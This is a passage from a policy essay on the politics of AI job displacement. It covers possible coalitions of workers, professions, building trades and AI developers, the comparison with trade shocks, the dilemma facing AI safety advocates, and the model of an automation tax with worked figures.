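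None of the seven groups clearly supports limits on data centres, although voters passed nearly every such measure in November 2026. Residents largely drove those measures, and they can object to a data centre without having lost any work. The row for less-educated workers is mostly "unclear" because nobody has identified the people a cascade displaces, so nobody has asked their views.

### A broad workers' alliance

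Graduates, clerks and most unions could unite behind workplace AI rules and compensation. Some union leaders already argue for this. In April 2026 several of them joined Senator Sanders at a press conference where he said that AI could displace blue-collar and white-collar workers (Shapero, *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*). He renewed his call to pause AI development until there were safety nets for people who lost their jobs, according to Futurism's *Injury to One*. In September, unions in California urged the governor to sign new protections against AI at work (CBS News, *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections*, 2026).

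The alliance needs displaced workers to learn that AI contributed to their job loss, unions to leave data centres out of the bargain, and compensation to cover graduates who never got a first job as well as clerks who lost their jobs.

Support for young workers is the hardest to design. In the ChinaTalk interview *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie think tank points out that governments usually compensate older workers, such as a 55-year-old steelworker, with wage insurance or early retirement, but a 22-year-old can't retire. Leicht tentatively prefers a subsidy for hiring junior office staff, because each firm would rather recruit people other firms have trained than hire juniors itself.

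If the subsidy worked, it would also help clerks, since a graduate with an analyst's job doesn't apply for a clerical one. But if it covered hiring anyone aged 22 to 27, it could encourage an insurance office to replace a 45-year-old clerk with a graduate. Leicht also concedes that the subsidised jobs might disappear when the subsidy ends.

Shorter hours are another possible demand. Shawn Fain, president of the car workers' union, wants a 32-hour week, and Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) suggests that this could be common ground with some AI leaders. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published plans for an economy with advanced AI, including proposals for shorter working weeks and public wealth funds. A bank that cut its analysts' week from 40 hours to 32 would need 125 analysts to work the hours that 100 did before. But if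 it kept weekly pay the same, each hour would cost 25% more, which would make AI more attractive.

The alliance would probably split over data centres. Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), an essay by the organiser Stephen Lerner, urges unions to join the opposition now. Doing so would win them the support of the residents who won the November votes but lose them the support of the building trades. Jacobin suggests that construction unions could help avoid this split by using their strong position to demand job protection from AI companies. The construction unions' published agreements so far deal mainly with training, labour standards and building projects.

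### Professions protect themselves

Lawyers, doctors and accountants can act without a broader workers' alliance. They have professional bodies, deal regularly with state governments, and can ask for a narrow rule that a qualified person must do or approve certain work. Leicht expects many occupations to compete for such exemptions, and the ones with the strongest lobbies to get them.

This outcome is likely if AI threatens professions one at a time and each finds it easier to get its own rule than to campaign for a general one. The cascade would then continue among graduates without a licence.

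Leicht doubts that these protections can last. A company that uses only AI could sell something close to legal advice at a much lower price, without calling it that. Lawyers would then have to get the company's chatbot banned, and after that the free models that anyone can run on their own computer.

He is probably right about advice, but less so about work that requires a signature. A client can ask a chatbot whether a contract is fair, but a listed company can't publish audited accounts unless an auditor signs them. Protection is therefore likely to last longest where a court, regulator or investor requires a named person to take responsibility.

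### Displaced workers blame someone else

A clerk who doesn't know why she lost her job may blame graduates, immigrants or big cities. People in survey experiments often responded to automation by asking for limits on imports or immigration, so this could happen without anyone deceiving her, but only if a party offers her one of these explanations.

In *AI & Jobs*, an August 2025 essay, Leicht describes how Republicans could argue that AI is eliminating office jobs in Democratic cities while creating construction work in Republican states. Democratic politicians would face anxious voters, and Republicans could treat the losses as other people's problem. The resulting laws might restrict immigration or ban degree requirements but would not regulate AI.

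A cascade would undermine this story by spreading losses beyond the cities. If graduates moved home and took clerical jobs in small towns, Republican voters would lose work too. The party has also tied itself closely to AI companies, and Leicht thinks a party gains little by campaigning against something that happened while it was in power.

Sympathy could also get in the way. Leicht told ChinaTalk that many people would identify with young graduates more than they did with steelworkers, because they have children or know people who hoped studying would lead to a good career. This is in tension with his earlier suggestion that some Republican voters might enjoy seeing professionals lose their jobs. Both reactions are plausible, and a voter's reaction probably depends partly on their own family. For example, a clerk has more reason to care about AI if her daughter is applying for analyst jobs.

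### Building trades and AI developers

The alliance for fast construction already exists. Cawley (2026), in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*, says the American Infrastructure Alliance's first job is to stop states from blocking AI data centres. Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers* describes building trades unions and businesses campaigning for "common-sense" regulation of development. Such an alliance would accept standards on power, water and labour in return for permission to build.

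A coalition between construction workers and data centre companies needs only a lot of data centre work, a shortage of other construction work and companies that want political help, so it doesn't depend on a cascade. A cascade could strengthen it for a while if displaced workers saw construction as their best chance of a job.

The weak point in this coalition is that the companies can build abroad, where an electricians' local in Ohio can't follow the work. Leicht says the United States is running short of sites where a company can get power quickly, and that building in allied countries such as Australia would spread the political burden.

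Companies might also pay residents directly. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Leicht, suggested offering every household in a town $20,000 a year for ten years. This would cost $1 billion in a town of 5,000 households. Leicht agreed payments could overcome local opposition, but he doubted they would work on state or national politicians. If he is right, the companies will still need the unions' support in state capitals.

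The alliance would also weaken as the building work ran out. Leicht doubts that construction and similar manual work can absorb many office workers in the long run, since companies will eventually have built most of the data centres they need.

### How far the comparison with trade holds

Import competition is the best precedent for a cascade's politics, but AI differs from it in ways that favour different outcomes.

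**Geography.** Job losses from imports were concentrated in particular towns, many in districts that either party could win. Jobs exposed to AI are mostly in Democratic cities, and displaced clerks could live anywhere. Leicht thinks this spread could make the issue bigger, because most people would know somebody who had lost a job to AI (*AI Policy & Labor Politics*, an essay from February 2025). That may be true of opinion polls, but voters have more influence on elections to Congress when they are concentrated. A thousand angry voters can decide a seat if they live in one close district, but rarely if they are spread across 100 districts. This makes it more likely that displaced workers will blame someone else, since Republicans have less reason to compete for the votes of exposed workers.

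A workers' alliance is easier to form when the people being blamed are in the same country. Congress could tax Chinese furniture but couldn't regulate Chinese factories, whereas the leading AI companies in the United States are American, have famous owners and must obey American law. *AI populism's warning shots* describes people who see AI as something that out-of-touch billionaires are forcing on the public to cut jobs and watch people. But China is back in the debate as a rival. *Press Play To Continue* (Leicht 2026) reports that moderate Democrats attacked the moratorium bill as "China First" when Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced it. That argument helps the alliance for construction.

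The first people to lose work to imports were often factory workers who shared a workplace and sometimes a union, whereas the first to lose work to AI seem to be young graduates who have never worked together. Americans with degrees vote more than those without, but young people vote less than older ones, so young graduates have no clear advantage in turnout. They do have contacts near power. Leicht noted in 2025 that congressional staff and consulting analysts could already see AI doing junior research work. Still, the skilled workers with real organisations are the ones who hold a licence, so the licensed professions are better placed to form a coalition.

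Gradual job losses favour the professions, which have time to write rules protecting themselves, while sudden losses would favour a workers' alliance. China's share of world manufacturing exports took ten years to triple, and the effect on House seats first appeared in 2010. The fall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI has taken about three and a half years so far, and has come through reduced hiring, which produces few dramatic events. Schneider told Leicht that AI job losses would become front-page news if they hit just one industry, region or interest group quickly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years, a much faster rise than any that imports caused.

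Governments can tax imported goods at the border, but AI doesn't pass through customs. The nearest equivalents to a tariff are a tax on automation, a limit on how employers use AI, or a local ban on data centres. The ban is the easiest for voters to see, and like the 2018 tariffs, it could win votes without restoring any jobs.

An AI equivalent of Trade Adjustment Assistance would be even weaker. Officials approve trade assistance for a group of workers after checking that imports contributed to their layoffs. Under the same kind of test for AI, a clerk who lost out to a graduate would have to show why the bank across town had stopped hiring analysts. To reach such workers, an AI programme would have to pay people according to their income or time out of work, whatever the cause. If Congress copied the trade programme instead, graduates who never had a job and clerks who couldn't prove the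 cause would get nothing. This makes it more likely that displaced workers would blame someone else.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested competing political messages about AI and automation in several countries. The messages changed which policies people preferred, as expected, but made them less willing to take part in political action and less likely to support extreme petitions. The study concludes that AI may not polarise voters as past economic shocks did. If so, groups that can lobby without mass support, such as professional bodies and the construction alliance, have the advantage. Voters did turn out against data centres, but voting took little effort and the ballot named a specific place or project.

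### The dilemma for safety advocates

Safety advocates want rules for the most capable models, and they need allies to get them. In his February 2025 essay, Leicht argued that jobs would crowd out other AI issues and leave advocates with three risky choices:

- They could side with workers who fear losing their jobs. Supporters of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, did something like this when they sought the backing of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union. But such an alliance makes it harder to persuade officials who like the technology.
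- They could side with the technology's enthusiasts, since many advocates also believe that AI could do enormous good. A public backlash against the industry would then hurt them too.
- They could stay out of the argument and offer technical proposals to both parties. Politicians might then see no reason to spend effort on safety, and one organisation that broke ranks could make all the others look partisan.

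Leicht's later writing deals with what a jobs coalition would win. Workers object to AI in banks, offices and hospitals, but some of the dangers that safety advocates fear most come from models that only the developer uses, which thieves could steal or the company could lose control of. He told ChinaTalk that 10% unemployment would lead to a pause in deploying AI, but not necessarily in developing it, so companies could keep building stronger models for their own use.

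Suppose a company uses 60 units of computing power to serve customers and 40 for research. A law then limits AI in workplaces, which reduces what customers need to 40 units. If the company moves the spare 20 to research, its research computing rises by half. But its revenue has also fallen, perhaps by a third, so it can afford less new computing power the following year. Whether the law speeds up or slows down research depends largely on whether investors make up the lost revenue.

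In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht adds that safety advocates would be the weakest members of a broad coalition against AI. People worried about jobs, wealth and the environment have larger lobbies and more voters, so negotiators would drop safety demands first. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht (2026) cites the defeats of federal preemption as a warning. Musicians, safety campaigners and conservatives could all oppose the same bill for different reasons, but to pass a law they would have to agree on its contents.

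*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that a movement against AI is coming whatever safety advocates do, so they should join it and steer it. The reply calls it odd to assume that safety advocates could make a pause popular but couldn't affect its terms. A comment under the reply points to a clause in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill that would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws that protect workers, the environment and humanity from AI, including from existential risks. At least one bill from the jobs side of the coalition therefore addresses catastrophic risk. Leicht answers that effective controls would take a long time to build, and that most opponents of AI wouldn't insist on them.

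A more general reply is that any coalition able to regulate AI builds the capacity to pass and enforce both workplace and safety laws. Passing a workplace law would require legislators who understood AI and a majority willing to defy the industry. Enforcing it would require the government to have expert staff and the power to demand records from companies. Each of these would make a safety law easier to pass or enforce.

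How much would carry over depends on whom the law covers. An inspector who checks whether an insurance office warned its clerks about new software learns nothing about a developer's unreleased model. A law that put duties on developers would help safety officials much more. Leicht wants governments to get AI companies' data on how customers use their models, so that officials can see whether AI is helping workers or replacing them. If the same law also covered how AI companies use models internally, both labour and safety officials could use it.

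The reply also assumes that an incomplete law is better than none. Leicht denies that this holds for a pause, because money, chips and researchers could move to countries that didn't join. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* says that some safety advocates would accept a moratorium on data centres for the delay alone. The danger is smaller for workplace AI rules, because they wouldn't stop anyone from building models. Their worst likely effect on safety is the shift towards internal use, which falling revenue would partly offset. Leicht's dilemma is therefore serious for advocates who want a pause, but milder for those who would support workplace rules in exchange for votes on audits.

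Advocates have little practice making such exchanges. *AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement* says that almost no major safety organisation has worked on building coalitions, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement raised the alarm before it had a broad coalition to respond. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *Position* that the safety field should make the future of work a priority, including support for people who have to change jobs.

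There are signs that the two sides can work together. In October 2026, Guardrails Action and other progressive groups warned politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Sending a letter before an election is much easier than refusing a popular jobs bill because it lacks audits, so the letter doesn't show that Leicht is wrong about what would happen in a negotiation.

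### Taxing automation

A tax on automation is the policy closest to a tariff on AI, and *The AI Layoff Trap* makes an economic case for such a tax. When a firm replaces a worker with AI, it keeps all the savings in wages, but the worker then spends less, and that loss is spread across every firm that used to sell to her. Each firm therefore automates more than would be best for all of them together.

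In the paper's illustrative example, seven identical firms have workers who each cost $80,000 a year. AI does the same job for $24,000, so replacing a worker saves $56,000. A displaced worker recovers 30% of their pay from other work or benefits and loses the other $56,000. The worker would have spent half of that lost income on these firms' products, so the seven firms lose $28,000 in sales, or $4,000 each. The firm that replaced the worker gains $52,000, while the seven together gain only $28,000.

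In this example, the cost of adapting each further job rises by $800 for every percentage point of its workforce that a firm has already replaced. Each firm stops at 65% of jobs, where that cost equals its own gain from automating another job. The seven firms would earn the most if they all stopped at 35%, but each earns more by going to 65% whatever the others do, so a voluntary promise to stop wouldn't hold. A tax of $24,000 on each automated job, equal to the sales the other six firms lose because of it, makes 35% the most profitable choice for every firm.

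The result depends heavily on who gets the revenue. The next table applies the model to these numbers and gives changes per original job, compared with no automation. The last row assumes that automation stays at 35%.

| | Employers' profit | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | +$1,300 | −$36,400 |
| Tax, with revenue returned to employers | +$4,900 | −$19,600 |
| Tax, with revenue spent elsewhere | −$3,500 | −$19,600 |
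| Tax, with revenue paid to displaced workers | +$700 | −$11,200 |

Employers as a group should want the tax if they get the revenue back, but otherwise they do better without it. Workers gain from the tax in every case, and gain most if the revenue goes to them. The two sides would therefore fight over $8,400 per original job, even though the tax could in theory make both better off.

In the model, other popular policies do less. A universal basic income and a tax on profits change how much money people and firms have, but not whether replacing one more worker is profitable. Retraining, severance pay and shares for workers reduce the problem without removing it. An agreement among only some of the firms wouldn't remove it either. If four of the seven firms agreed to act together, they would stop at 50% while the other three went on to 65%.

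That result suggests a substitute for the tax. In sectoral bargaining, unions and employers negotiate for a whole industry. An industry standards board sets minimum conditions for the industry. Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* recommends both as ways to give workers more say over AI. A sector-wide deal could in principle work where a voluntary one can't, because if the law bound all seven firms to it, none could gain by breaking it.

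The model leaves out a good deal, and the paper's measure of loss doesn't count one benefit to people who keep their jobs. Firms in the model produce as much as before, so weaker spending lowers prices and those people can buy more with their pay. If displaced workers ended up in better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation. The paper describes a weakness in how markets work and doesn't claim that a crisis has begun. Profits falling during mass layoffs would be the sign to look for.

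A cascade would make the problem worse than ordinary statistics show. Suppose a displaced analyst on $80,000 becomes a clerk on $45,000, which is 56% of her old pay. If workers spend half their income on the firms' products, the firms lose $17,500 in sales. But if she displaced a clerk who now earns nothing, the two workers have lost $80,000 in total, and the firms lose $40,000 in sales. A government that set the tax by following only the workers whose jobs AI took would set it too low.

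An automation tax would also require a count of lost jobs, which would be hard to produce. The paper suggests using payroll and purchasing records, which could work when a bank lays off 500 analysts and buys software. But AI seems to have reduced junior employment mainly by slowing hiring, and payroll records don't show the people a bank decided not to recruit. A new firm that never employed analysts would have no earlier records for comparison. The paper also warns that a tax in only one country could push automation abroad, so governments might have to coordinate or impose a charge at the border.

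Some politicians have proposed a simpler tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process. Leicht opposes it because it would tax a firm that keeps all its staff and gives them AI tools as much as one that uses the same amount of AI to replace them. He would instead raise the corporate income tax to pay for hiring subsidies or other help. In the Layoff Trap model, raising the corporate income tax wouldn't change how much firms automate. This suits Leicht, who wants revenue without discouraging useful AI, whereas the paper aims to discourage some automation.

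An automation tax could unite downgraded graduates, clerks and office workers' unions, since all of them gain when firms replace fewer people. Shops and restaurants that lose customers when office workers lose pay might join them, though each has only a small stake. Supporters of basic income could support or oppose the tax. A guest contributor to Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can’t Stop AI Layoffs*, who campaigns for basic income, accepts the paper's main idea but rejects its conclusion about basic income. According to the paper, that conclusion applies only to the simple version of basic income it models.

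The tax would also divide unions. If employers automated 35% of jobs instead of 65%, they would need less computing power, so the building trades would have fewer data centres to build. The tax would directly cut the sales of AI developers that support public wealth funds and a modern tax system. Safety advocates might welcome slower growth in the industry's revenue, but the tax wouldn't apply to a developer that used a new model only for its own research and had never employed people to do that work.
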